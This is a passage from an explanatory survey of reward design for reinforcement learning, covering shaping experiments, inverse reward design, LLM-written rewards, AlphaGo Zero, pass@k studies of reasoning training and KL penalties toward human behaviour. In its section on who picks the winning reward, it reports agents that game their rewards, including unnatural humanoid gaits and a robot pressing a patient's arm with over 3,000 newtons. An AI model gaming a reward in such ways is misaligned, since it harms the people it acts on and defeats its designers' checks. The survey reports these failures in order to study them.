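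Sixteen students had 45 minutes to try each method of helping an agent learn a game in which two predators chase prey on a grid. With shaping, 15 of them produced agents that did better than the unaided agent. During training, the shaped agents took an average of 45 turns to catch the prey, compared with 110 with similarity functions, 132 with abstraction and 144 with no help. Fourteen of the students used the same simple shaping reward, given for moving towards the prey.

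Another sixteen students worked on the video game Super Mario, and 11 of their 16 shaped agents failed to beat the unaided agent. The other methods did about as badly, with 10 failures for abstraction and 13 for similarity functions. In Mario, moving towards the goal means moving right, often into enemies and gaps, so no single rule was enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues mainly blame the time limit, since each test took up to half a minute.

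They conclude that shaping is the most natural method for most designers, but the students' ratings are less clear. Students who worked on the chase game found shaping and abstraction about equally suitable, while those who worked on Mario rated shaping the least suitable of the three methods.

The experts had as much time as they wanted, and all their agents beat the unaided one. The expert on the chase game tried about a dozen shaping functions, and the first was the best. The Mario expert's best was his first or second, and he said they got worse the more time he put in. This is only two people's experience, but Booth and colleagues also found that many participants abandoned a good reward for a worse one.

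### The written reward as evidence

A reward function may be right only for the situations its designer had in mind, and an agent could allow for that. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants rather than as a definition of it. In their example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never thinks of lava, so her reward has no penalty for it, and a robot that optimizes the reward as written may drive through lava on a new map.

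Their method considers many possible true rewards and calculates how likely the designer would have been to write the actual reward if each of them were true:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(βV)

V is how good the resulting behaviour would be in the training environment, according to the true reward. β is the designer's assumed level of skill. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward. The training maps contain no lava, so V doesn't depend on the true reward for lava, and the written reward provides no evidence about it.

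Suppose each step loses the agent 1 point. A direct route takes four steps and crosses two lava squares, and a detour takes eight steps and avoids the lava. The agent considers it equally likely that a lava square is worth −10, 0 or +10. The direct route is worth −24, −4 or +16, depending on the value of lava, and the detour is always worth −8. An agent that maximized its average reward would cross the lava, because the direct route averages −4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore make the agent choose the route with the best worst case, which is the detour.

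In grid-world tests, this agent avoided lava much more reliably than one that took the reward literally. It worked less well when it first had to sort the terrain into known types, because it could mistake lava for the target. Its caution would also make it avoid an unexpected pot of gold, for the same reason it avoids lava.

The method assumes that designers choose rewards that are roughly right for the training environment and that their errors follow no pattern. Booth and colleagues' results support the first assumption fairly well, since most rewards worked in the easy layouts. They count against the second, because many participants made the same mistake of judging states one at a time.

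### Comparing a reward with people's preferences

Designers can also test a reward against recorded attempts. The *trajectory alignment coefficient* compares the reward with a person's choice of the better attempt in each of several pairs. If the preferred attempt has the higher return in P pairs and the lower return in Q pairs, with no ties, the coefficient is (P − Q)/(P + Q). A reward that matches the person's choice on 12 of 15 pairs scores (12 − 3)/15 = 0.6.

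In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. All 11 saw 15 pairs of video clips, an expert's preferences and the return each clip earned under their current weights. Six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained with those six participants' final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, versus 20% for the other five, and the six also reported a lower workload. The groups were small, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

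Everyone could have worked out the coefficient from the returns, so the benefit probably came from having a single number to improve. Nobody trained an agent while choosing the weights, which removes the usual way of overfitting to one algorithm. But a reward can match all 15 preferences and still encourage bad behaviour that none of the clips show.

Tuning the weights was still slow with the coefficient, taking participants an average of 44 adjustments, compared with 50 without it. So Muslimani and colleagues also developed a way to learn the reward directly from preferences by maximising a smooth version of the coefficient.

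*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) proposes a process that starts with the designer's objectives. The designer lists them and asks why each one matters, which turns "avoid traffic" into "minimize time", for example. The designer then picks measurable outcomes and sets their weights by asking a person to compare hypothetical results. Shi and Knox have worked out the theory but have not yet tested whether designers do better with it.

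### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now run the whole loop. The best-known early system is Eureka, which Ma and colleagues presented in 2024. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes its method, in which a language model reads the simulator's source code and a description of the task, then writes several reward programs. Eureka trains a policy with each, keeps the reward whose policy scores best on the task and gives the model a record of how the values of that reward's parts changed during training. The model then writes a new batch. In one batch of eight rewards for pressing a button with a robot arm, the success rates ranged from 0% to 89%.

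Many later systems change how the search works. *RF-Agent* (2026) keeps a tree of earlier rewards so that the model can return to promising ones. *MLREF* (2026) builds rewards from reusable modules and reports gains of 25.2% in locomotion and 6.6% in manipulation over earlier methods. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) points out that earlier systems give the model the results of training but leave it to infer which incentives caused a failure.

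It is unclear how much the added complexity helps. *A Bird's-Eye View* compares six published methods on up to 21 robot control tasks. REvolve, which keeps several populations of reward functions, did best overall, and no other method was consistently better than the rest. Only four of 30 design choices clearly helped, and some of those were simple, such as summarising the feedback.

More rounds also did not bring the rewards closer to those the benchmarks' designers had written. Across 40 combinations of method and robot-arm task, the distance fell significantly in one and rose in ten. This distance ignores differences due to potential-based shaping. Rewards closer to the designers' own did not lead to better scores either. The search may therefore be finding rewards that suit a particular learner, as Booth's participants did. The study used one algorithm and one training length for each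 benchmark, so it didn't test whether the winning rewards would work with others.

### Who picks the winner

Even when a language model writes the rewards, something has to decide which one is best, and the systems do this in different ways.

| System | How it picks the best reward |
|---|---|
| Eureka, RF-Agent | The benchmark's score for the trained policy |
| REvolve | People's preferences between videos |
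| RDA | A vision-language model's rating of images from an attempt |
| ROOT | A comparison of written assessments of each policy's behaviour |

Any flaw in this step affects the result. For *A Bird's-Eye View*, two of the researchers watched videos of trained policies. On a benchmark with a simulated humanoid, 9 of 67 policies earned more than 75% of the available reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural. The researchers then hand-wrote policies that hopped backwards or rocked in place, and these scored about as well. In another task, a robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

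A model that reviews video of the behaviour can catch some of these failures. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a four-legged robot that should trot but drags its hind legs and still earns a high reward for moving forward. The paper's system shows videos of each trained policy to a video-language model, which describes what is wrong, and other language models choose which earlier reward to revise. People preferred the system's results to those of other methods in 51% to 63% of comparisons, a modest advantage at best.

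Visual judgments can also miss important information. When Sadikoglu and colleagues asked for a sideways crab-crawl, a video-language model gave ROOT's policy 4.44 out of 5 and the policy from an older method, Text2Reward, 2.72. A measure based on the robot's contact with the ground favored Text2Reward, 65% to 48%, though Text2Reward's result varied a lot. In *A Bird's-Eye View*, people's ratings of whether a robot had completed its task correlated with the benchmark score at 0.78 for simple arm tasks but only 0.36 for assistive tasks, where success can depend on forces that a video doesn't show.

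Automation therefore changes where the designer's bias enters more than it reduces that bias. The language model, instead of the designer, now guesses what each part of the behaviour should be worth, but the designer's assumptions still enter through the task description and the method for selecting the best candidate. People still have to check that selection. In *A Bird's-Eye View*, a model had been scoring videos in which the camera angle hid the part of the task that mattered, and the researchers discovered this by watching the videos themselves.

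## Starting from human examples or from nothing

Designers also influence what an agent learns by choosing what it knows before it receives any reward. In the maze, a robot that began by copying the western route could keep it permanently, even though the eastern route was shorter. Human examples save the agent a lot of exploration, but they may limit it to human ways of doing the task.

The best-known test of this trade-off comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. The AI company DeepMind first built programs that learned from human games, then one that started from random play.

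### Learning Go with and without human games

The first version of AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. Its policy network learned to predict human experts' moves and then improved through reinforcement learning. A separate value network learned to predict the winner from a given position. AlphaGo chose its moves using *Monte Carlo tree search*, which simulates many possible continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. A later version, AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016.

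Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, introduced AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games. It had a single network, with random weights at first, that gave both a probability for each move and a prediction of the winner. The program played against itself and ran 1,600 simulations before each move. Because the search looks ahead, it usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone, so the network can learn by imitating the search. The improved network then makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats. Apart from a small term that keeps the weights from growing too large, training minimised

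(z − v)² − Σ π log p.

Here z is the result of the game (1 for a win, −1 for a loss) and v is the network's prediction of it. For each move, π is the search's probability and p is the network's, and the sum runs over all moves. If the search gave a move 70% and the network gave it 20%, the second term would push the network's probability up towards 70%.

Self-play also avoids the long wait for a first reward. When two equally bad players meet, one of them still wins, so every game provides something to learn from.

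After three days of training and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero played AlphaGo Lee under the conditions of the Lee Sedol match and won 100–0. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days and 29 million games. This version won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, a program that started from human games and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. Silver and colleagues also rated the programs on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games.

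| Program | Starting point | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days) | Random play | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | Human games | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Human games | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo (2015 version) | Human games | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | Random play | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of what people know about Go, though in a different order. After three hours of training it concentrated on capturing stones, like a human beginner, and after 19 hours its games showed the basics of territory and of keeping groups alive. It also found several *joseki*, the standard corner sequences of professional play. After 47 hours its most frequent corner sequence was the 3–3 invasion, which professionals often use, but it later switched to a variation that nobody had known. *Ladders*, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, are among the first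 things people learn, but AlphaGo Zero learned them much later.

### What the Go matches compare

AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win over AlphaGo Lee is weak evidence about the value of human games, because the two programs differed in much more than their starting points. To measure the effect of the network's design, Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same set of self-play games. Switching to a newer type of network added more than 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more. Even the final AlphaGo Zero was only 1,446 points above AlphaGo Lee, so these two changes could account for most of the gap.

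In another test, the network design was the same on both sides. Silver and colleagues trained one network only to predict moves and results from a collection of human games. On a separate set of professional games, it gave the highest probability to the move actually played 54.3% of the time, compared with 49.0% for the self-taught network. It also played better at first, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of training. (Silver and colleagues write that the human-trained network was better at predicting who won the professional games as well, but their own table gives it the larger error, 0.207 against 0.177.)

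This test shows that predicting human moves is a different skill from winning. The human-trained network never went on to learn from its own games, so the test doesn't show that a human starting point is harmful.

AlphaGo Master did go on to learn that way, with the same learning algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero, so the 89–11 match is the closest to a fair comparison. But Master also used handcrafted descriptions of the board and quick simulated games to judge positions, and either could have made it weaker. The matches prove that a Go program can become superhuman without human games, but they only suggest that human games limit how good it can get.

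### How blank the slate was

Silver and colleagues describe AlphaGo Zero as starting from a blank slate, but they also list the knowledge of Go that it used. The program had the complete rules, which let it simulate future positions, identify legal moves and score finished games. Its input had the same grid structure as the board. It also used the symmetry of Go, rotating and reflecting each position to produce eight versions. The list does not include some other human choices, such as basing the network design on image recognition and tuning the search settings with a network from an earlier run.

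AlphaGo Zero played without a restriction that all previous Go programs had used, which stopped a player from filling in its own *eyes*, the empty points that keep a group of stones alive. It had to learn for itself that filling them is usually a bad idea.

Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, argued that the "blank slate" claim was overstated. Marcus, a psychologist, describes the abilities of any person or machine as

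cognition = f(a, r, k, e),

where a stands for built-in algorithms, r for built-in ways of representing things, k for built-in knowledge and e for experience. On a true blank slate, r and k would be zero, and a would be little more than a rule for adjusting weights after a reward. In AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's programmers supplied the tree search, which counts towards both a and r. They also supplied convolutional layers, a network structure that recognises the same pattern of stones anywhere on the board, as well as the rules and the symmetries.

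Marcus contrasts this with DeepMind's earlier system for Atari video games, which received only the screen, the score and the possible joystick moves, and had no tree search. He suspects, without evidence, that DeepMind tried this system on Go and failed, and he infers that AlphaGo Zero owes part of its strength to the extra structure. He also concedes that his case for building in more knowledge is weaker than his case that DeepMind removed less knowledge than it claimed.

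AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, did not use some of what Marcus lists. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) used one algorithm for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), and trained a separate network for each game. They dropped the rotations and reflections, even for Go, and used the same search settings for all three games except for the amount of random exploration.

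AlphaZero still beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40. This shows that a program can reach this level without built-in knowledge of the board's symmetry, though the comparison is not controlled, since AlphaZero used 5,000 specialised chips to generate its training games. AlphaZero also won 28 games and drew 72 against the chess program Stockfish, and won 90, drew 2 and lost 8 against the shogi program Elmo.

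AlphaZero still needed the rules to look ahead. DeepMind's next program, MuZero (2019), learned to predict the consequences of its moves and searched through those predictions instead. It was given the legal moves for the actual position, but not for the positions it predicted. It matched AlphaZero at all three board games, and the same algorithm set a new record on a standard set of Atari games. Marcus had expected that covering both kinds of game would take more built-in machinery than either system had. In his terms, MuZero had less built-in knowledge (k) but a more elaborate algorithm (a), because it had to learn a model of the game as well as how to play. All three programs used tree search and convolutional layers, which Marcus considered the most important ingredients.

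Starting from random play also takes a lot of computation, because an untrained network guides the search almost at random. Wang, Preuss and Plaat (2020), in *Warm-Start AlphaZero Self-Play Search Enhancements*, gave the search other sources of information for the first five rounds of training, none of them drawn from human games. One source was the result of playing random moves to the end of the game. In some versions, the weight on this information fell steadily as the network improved, much like the fading advice of Behboudian and colleagues. The added information led to stronger players in small versions of Othello, Connect Four and Gobang.

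### The human prior in a language model

Reward-based training for reasoning starts with a language model that has already learned to predict huge amounts of human text. This gives the model a strong *prior*, meaning a tendency that exists before any reward. A model with random weights would write random tokens, and practically none of its attempts would be correct. It would have almost no successes to learn from, unlike a Go program, which can win games against an equally weak opponent.

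DeepSeek-R1-Zero is thus closer to AlphaGo Master than to AlphaGo Zero, even though it had no worked examples of reasoning before its reward-based training. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that DeepSeek made R1's reasoning easier to read by first training the model on thousands of examples it had collected of reasoning in a conversational, human-like style, and later rewarding it for keeping to one language.

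After a round of reinforcement learning, the model generated new solutions. DeepSeek selected the best ones, mixed them with examples of other tasks, such as writing, and trained the model on the combined set. This set had about 800,000 samples, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). A second round of reinforcement learning then added rewards for being helpful and harmless.

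The human-style examples mainly improved how the model communicated. At first they made it worse at competition mathematics than R1-Zero. Later training stages raised R1's final score on the AIME to 79.8%, about two points above R1-Zero. Since R1 also had more training and different rewards, the final scores don't isolate the effect of the examples.

### Giving a model reasoning habits

Examples can also give a model habits that reward-based training can build on. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* using Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

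Two small models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, went through the same reinforcement learning. Both started with low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only 30%. Before training, Qwen was already more likely to check its work, abandon a failing approach, set intermediate goals and work backwards from the target. Llama rarely did any of these things, and reinforcement learning can only strengthen habits that appear in successful attempts.

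To test whether the habits caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues briefly trained Llama on another language model's solutions that contained them. After the same reinforcement learning as before, Llama did as well as Qwen or better, even when all the example solutions had wrong answers. Examples with no reasoning, or with meaningless filler of the same length, left it at 30% to 35%. The gain therefore came from the habits, not from correct answers or longer responses.

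The designer's examples suggested ways to reason, and the reward determined which of them Llama used more as training went on. When the examples contained all four habits, Llama came to check its work and change approach more often, but it set fewer intermediate goals and worked backwards less.

These examples all came from Countdown, so Gandhi and colleagues also tried a more general approach. They selected mathematical web pages that showed the four habits, had a language model rewrite them as questions with reasoning and answers, and trained Llama on the result. After reinforcement learning, Llama again matched Qwen. A control set, rewritten the same way from pages with few of these habits, brought little improvement. The final test was still Countdown, where trying a combination and starting over clearly helps, so other tasks may depend on different habits.

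### Whether training goes beyond the starting model

If reinforcement learning mostly strengthens what a model already does, it may not be able to teach the model to solve anything new. Researchers test this by giving the model many attempts at each problem, both before and after training. They then compare *pass@k*, the share of problems the model solves at least once in k attempts.

Suppose a test has two problems. Before training, a model solves the first in 30% of its attempts and the second in 2%. After training, it solves the first in 90% and never solves the second. If p is the success rate per attempt on a problem, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Pass@k is the average of this chance over the two problems.

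| Attempts (k) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 10 | 58% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

The trained model is much better on a single attempt, but it can solve only one of the two problems. In practice, researchers don't know p, so they draw n attempts, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random selection of k attempts includes at least one correct one. This chance is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With one success in four attempts, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5.

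Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found the same pattern in real models. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the starting models caught up and usually overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. In one run, they trained a model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights) on 2,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others.

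| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Some of the later decline may come from overfitting to the training problems. Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 rose by 16 points on those problems but by only 3 on the new ones.

Yue and colleagues also compared which problems the models could solve before and after training. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a starting model solved 23 at least once, and the trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved 19 of the 20 that the trained model solved.

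A model can guess the right answer to a mathematics problem after faulty reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems. For 24 of 25 hard school-level problems, the starting model had produced at least one solution with valid reasoning. Lucky success is even less likely in programming, because a program must pass every test.

They attribute the limit to the model's prior, its existing tendency to write some things rather than others. A language model can choose from so many sequences of words that an attempt far from its usual writing is almost certain to be nonsense and earn no reward. Reinforcement learning therefore rewards solutions the model was already fairly likely to write. By contrast, training on solutions from a stronger model, known as *distillation*, raised the chance of success at every number of attempts they tested, apparently by teaching the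 model new ways of reasoning.

However, "already able to solve" is a matter of degree. With enough attempts, even random typing would produce a correct solution. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that their starting models succeeded within 128 to 1,024 attempts, which is a feasible number. Even so, a model becomes much more useful in practice when a solution it produced once in 500 attempts starts to appear most of the time, especially when nobody can check 500 answers.

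### Longer training and the 2026 results

One reply is that the training runs were too short. In a 2025 project called ProRL, Nvidia researchers trained a small model for much longer and on a wider range of tasks. They reported that it solved some problems that the starting model had failed in every attempt.

Long training runs are hard to keep stable. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), performance on programming problems dropped suddenly when one run continued with the same settings, and in other cases progress stalled. The remedy was to reset the optimiser (the procedure that updates the weights) and the reference policy (an earlier copy of the model that a KL penalty keeps the current model close to).

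*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) emphasizes the choice of problems more than the length of training. A model could learn something new from problems just beyond its ability, but it gets no training signal from them because none of its attempts are correct. The paper uses a curriculum that arranges the training problems so that the model begins to solve ones it could not solve before.

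Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, divided the improvement on a single attempt into three parts. *Finishing* means answering before the model's reasoning reaches the token limit, since an unfinished answer counts as wrong. *Reliability* means being right once finished. *Reach* means solving problems that the starting model finished eight times and got wrong every time, minus the reverse cases, in which only the starting model succeeds.

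For example, suppose a starting model finishes 60% of its attempts and gets 80% of those right, for a score of 48%. After training, it finishes 90% and gets 85% of those right, for a score of 76.5%. If reach is zero, Yang's method attributes 25.5 points of the gain to finishing (0.30 × 0.85) and 3 points to reliability (0.60 × 0.05).

Yang applied this to 20 published models and their starting models. Under tight limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing answers within the limit accounted for 82% of the change in scores. Much of the trained models' advantage disappeared when the starting models were allowed more tokens. On problems where the trained models did better at the 4,000-token limit, they scored 68% and the starting models scored 44%, but the starting models reached 80% when their limit rose to 64,000. In 16 of the 20 cases, the starting model already finished nearly all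 its answers within the limit used in training. Reliability on physics problems rose in all 16, by an average of about 3 points.

Reach never exceeded 2.1 points on any of the four test sets. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, and only five held up as real differences after more attempts or a closer reading. The results include a later version of ProRL, whose entire gain on physics at its training limit came from finishing. These low figures for reach depend partly on its definition, which excludes any problem where the starting model ran out of tokens on at least one of its eight attempts. If those problems count as unsolved, the ProRL model's reach rises to 6.7 points.

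In a separate run, Yang used reinforcement learning to train a model that already reasoned at length. Training halved the model's use of words such as "wait" and "actually", which signal a change of approach. By contrast, Gandhi's Llama changed approach more often as it improved. A model may start out changing approach too rarely or too often, and reinforcement learning shifts the habit in whichever direction increases the reward.

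Yang's main physics test could show little reach because it included only problems that another starting model could sometimes solve. Even on a harder physics set without this filter, reach stayed below 2 points. But all 20 models started from ones that could already reason at length, and much of that ability came from distillation, which is training on a stronger model's examples. Some of the new ways of reasoning may therefore have come from those examples, before the reward-based training began.

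## Keeping the agent close to human behaviour

Training on rewards can move a policy away from the human examples it started from. A designer who wants the agent to keep behaving somewhat like a person can penalize it throughout training for departing from human behaviour. The penalty may reduce the reward the agent earns, so the designer needs a reason to want human-like behaviour, usually that the agent will have to work with people, or at least among them.

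### Conventions that self-play misses

AlphaGo Zero could ignore human habits because Go has two players and one player's gain is the other's loss. In a balanced game of this kind, ideal self-play leads to a strategy that does not lose on average, whatever the opponent does. Games that involve cooperation have no such guarantee. Driving on the left works as well as driving on the right, as long as everyone does the same, so agents that train only with one another may settle on either. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) note in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that agents learning to communicate without human data would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

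Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player who controls 18 wins. Players write orders for their units and reveal them at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack, but only if the two orders match exactly, so allies have to anticipate each other's orders. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk. If nobody wins, each player's score is the square of their number of centres, divided by the sum of all players' squared counts. Seven equally good players would average one seventh, or 14.3%.

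In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA from random play, with no human data. DORA beat top human players in a two-player version of Diplomacy, with an average score of 87% over 26 games (78% after a correction for luck). In the seven-player game, they placed one copy of an agent among six copies of another. One of the opponents was SearchBot, an earlier agent built on human games.

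| Single agent | Six copies of | Single agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2% |

A lone SearchBot did badly against six copies of DORA, so DORA is not simply a weak player. Each kind of agent plays well among copies of itself but badly among copies of the other. Even two DORA agents trained in separate runs of the same method did poorly among each other's copies, which suggests that self-play settles on partly arbitrary conventions.

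### A price on unusual actions

To keep an agent near human conventions, the designer first needs a model of what people do. This is usually a network that imitates recorded human play and gives each action a probability π_h(a). The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, measures how far the agent's own probabilities π(a) are from these:

D(π‖π_h) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π_h(a)).

It is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as they separate. If Q(a) is the return the agent expects from action a, an agent with a *KL penalty* maximises

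Σ π(a)Q(a) − λD(π‖π_h),

where λ is the price of departing from human behaviour. The best policy is

π*(a) = π_h(a) exp(Q(a)/λ) / Z.

Z is the sum of π_h(a) exp(Q(a)/λ) over all actions, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is best, take its logarithm and rearrange to get Q(a) = λ log(π*(a)/π_h(a)) + λ log Z. Putting this into the objective turns it into

λ log Z − λD(π‖π*).

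The agent cannot change the first term. A KL divergence is never negative, so the second term is largest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals π*.

Suppose people have two actions, worth 0 and 1, and choose the better one 10% of the time. The formula multiplies their odds of choosing it, 1 to 9, by exp(1/λ).

| λ | Odds multiplied by | Probability of the better action |
|---|---|---|
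| 1 | 2.7 | 0.23 |
| 0.25 | 55 | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | over 0.999 |

At λ = 0.25, an agent that always took the better action would get a reward of 1 minus a penalty of 0.25 × log(1/0.1), or about 0.58, for a net of 0.42. An agent that copied people exactly would get 0.1 with no penalty. The mixture in the table nets about 0.46, more than either.

Actions of equal value keep the proportions in which people choose them, since the formula multiplies their probabilities by the same number. An action that people never take keeps a probability of zero at every λ, however valuable it is. Networks that imitate people usually give every action at least a tiny probability, so the agent can still learn to favour actions that people rarely or never take. If people choose a move once in a million times and it is worth 1 more than the alternatives, the agent will choose it about 2% of the time at λ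 = 0.1 and 99.8% of the time at λ = 0.05.

### Strong play that people can work with

Imitation alone tends to produce weak players. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, describe a chess network that imitates players rated 1900 to 1999 but plays hundreds of Elo points below them. They combined such networks with Monte Carlo tree search, which starts from the network's predictions and departs from them only where it finds something better. The search therefore works approximately like a KL penalty, and one setting controls how much weight the predictions get.

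With a suitable setting, the search beat the imitation network in more than 85% of games. It also predicted people's moves slightly more accurately (54.3% against 53.2% in chess, and 58.5% against 57.8% in Go), perhaps because strong human players also plan ahead. When Jacob and colleagues gave the network's suggestions too little weight, the search's predictions were less accurate than the network's.

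In Diplomacy, one agent used search with an explicit KL penalty for departing from human play, and was tested against six imitators of human players. With the penalty's weight λ set to 0.1, it predicted human orders about as well as pure imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much. At λ = 0.001, it beat the same kind of search without a penalty by about 5% in score and 6% in predicting human orders. DORA, by comparison, predicted only 29.1% of human orders.

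In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues built the penalty into self-play training and called the resulting agent Diplodocus. During training, each simulated player draws its own λ from a set of values. The higher the λ, the more closely the player follows human habits instead of playing near the optimum. In actual games, Diplodocus assumes that the other players vary in this way, which helps it anticipate human habits. It chooses most of its own moves with a λ of 0.0001, so it can avoid copying human mistakes.

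Two versions played in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that an agent was present but not which player it was. BRBot was an agent trained to do as well as possible against imitations of people.

| Agent | Average score | Rank among 43 regular participants |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% | 6 |
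| DORA | 13% | 32 |

With 50 games per agent, the standard errors are 3 to 4 points. The tournament results therefore don't show whether Diplodocus is stronger or weaker than BRBot or the best people, but DORA's deficit is too large to attribute to chance. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which. Each picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and a version of it as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

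Starting from human play was not enough to get this result. In games among AI agents, the two versions of Diplodocus averaged 28% and 29%. An agent that started from human games but trained without the penalty averaged 15%, barely more than DORA's 13%, and its moves became less human during training. Against human-like opponents, it did far worse than Diplodocus-High even when both used the same search at test time.

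DeepMind used the penalty for a different purpose in AlphaStar, which reached expert level at the video game StarCraft II. AlphaStar started from a policy trained on human games and, as Jacob and colleagues explain, received a KL penalty for departing from it during self-play, to help exploration and preserve a variety of strategies. This could work because, according to the formula, an agent under the penalty uses two equally good strategies in the same proportions as humans do, while maximising reward alone doesn't require it to keep both.

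### Driving with and without human data

Drivers, like Diplomacy players, depend on one another's habits. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) measured how much human data an agent needs to fit in with human drivers. Its simulated cars earned 1 for reaching a destination and lost 1 for a collision or for leaving the road. Some cars learned through self-play alone, while others also received a KL penalty for departing from a network that imitated 30 minutes of recorded human driving. Each policy trained on about 63 years of simulated driving, then drove one car among replayed recordings of human drivers in 10,000 new scenes.

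| | Self-play only | With 30 minutes of human data |
|---|---|---|
| At-fault collisions | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| Drives that left the road | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| Realism score | 0.680 | 0.725 |

The cars trained by self-play alone also drove too fast, because discounting rewards early arrival. People are usually content to arrive on time. Cars trained with the penalty took an average of 6.4 seconds to finish an episode, compared with 3.8 seconds without it, and left more space around other vehicles.

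Agents that drove more like people were not always safer. An imitation model trained on 52 days of human driving had the highest realism score, 0.755, but caused collisions in 1.6% of scenes and completed fewer drives. The increase in cars leaving the road may also come from the human data. In an earlier study, *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) found that a stronger penalty led to more of these errors. The imperfect recorded actions took the car off the road more than 12% of the time when replayed in the simulator. The reward corrected most of this, since the trained agents left the road only 2% to 4% of the time.

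Both driving studies use the reversed KL divergence, D(π_h‖π), which penalizes the agent only for neglecting actions that people take. The agent can therefore learn actions that never appear in the human data. For example, if people always choose an action worth 0 over one worth 1, an agent trained with this penalty at λ = 0.25 will still choose the better action 75% of the time. Jacob and colleagues, who used both directions, found that the exact form mattered little for their purposes.

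Replayed drivers cannot react to the agent, so these tests leave out an important part of driving with people. Cornelisse and colleagues also found that the at-fault collision rate rose to between 2.1% and 2.8% in the 200 most difficult scenes, though the penalty still helped there.

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that human driving data is unnecessary. It describes a policy trained in GIGAFLOW, a simulator built at Apple, over 1.6 billion km of self-play, or about 9,500 years of driving. Without any human examples, the policy beat the previous best results on three driving benchmarks, two of which use scenes from real recordings. In simulated traffic made up of cautious copies of itself, it averaged more than 3 million km between incidents.

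GIGAFLOW scored 0.62 for realism, higher than several systems that had learned from human driving. The score is not directly comparable with Cornelisse's, because GIGAFLOW trained on artificial maps, while Cornelisse's cars trained on scenes from the same dataset as the test.

However, GIGAFLOW's reward included a lot of human guidance. The agents earned rewards for staying centred in their lane and lost points for running red lights, ignoring stop signs and accelerating too sharply. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call this reward minimalistic, but Cornelisse and colleagues count nine individually tuned terms in it and present human data as a way to avoid that tuning. Either way, people supplied the traffic conventions, and the agents learned through self-play to drive well within them.

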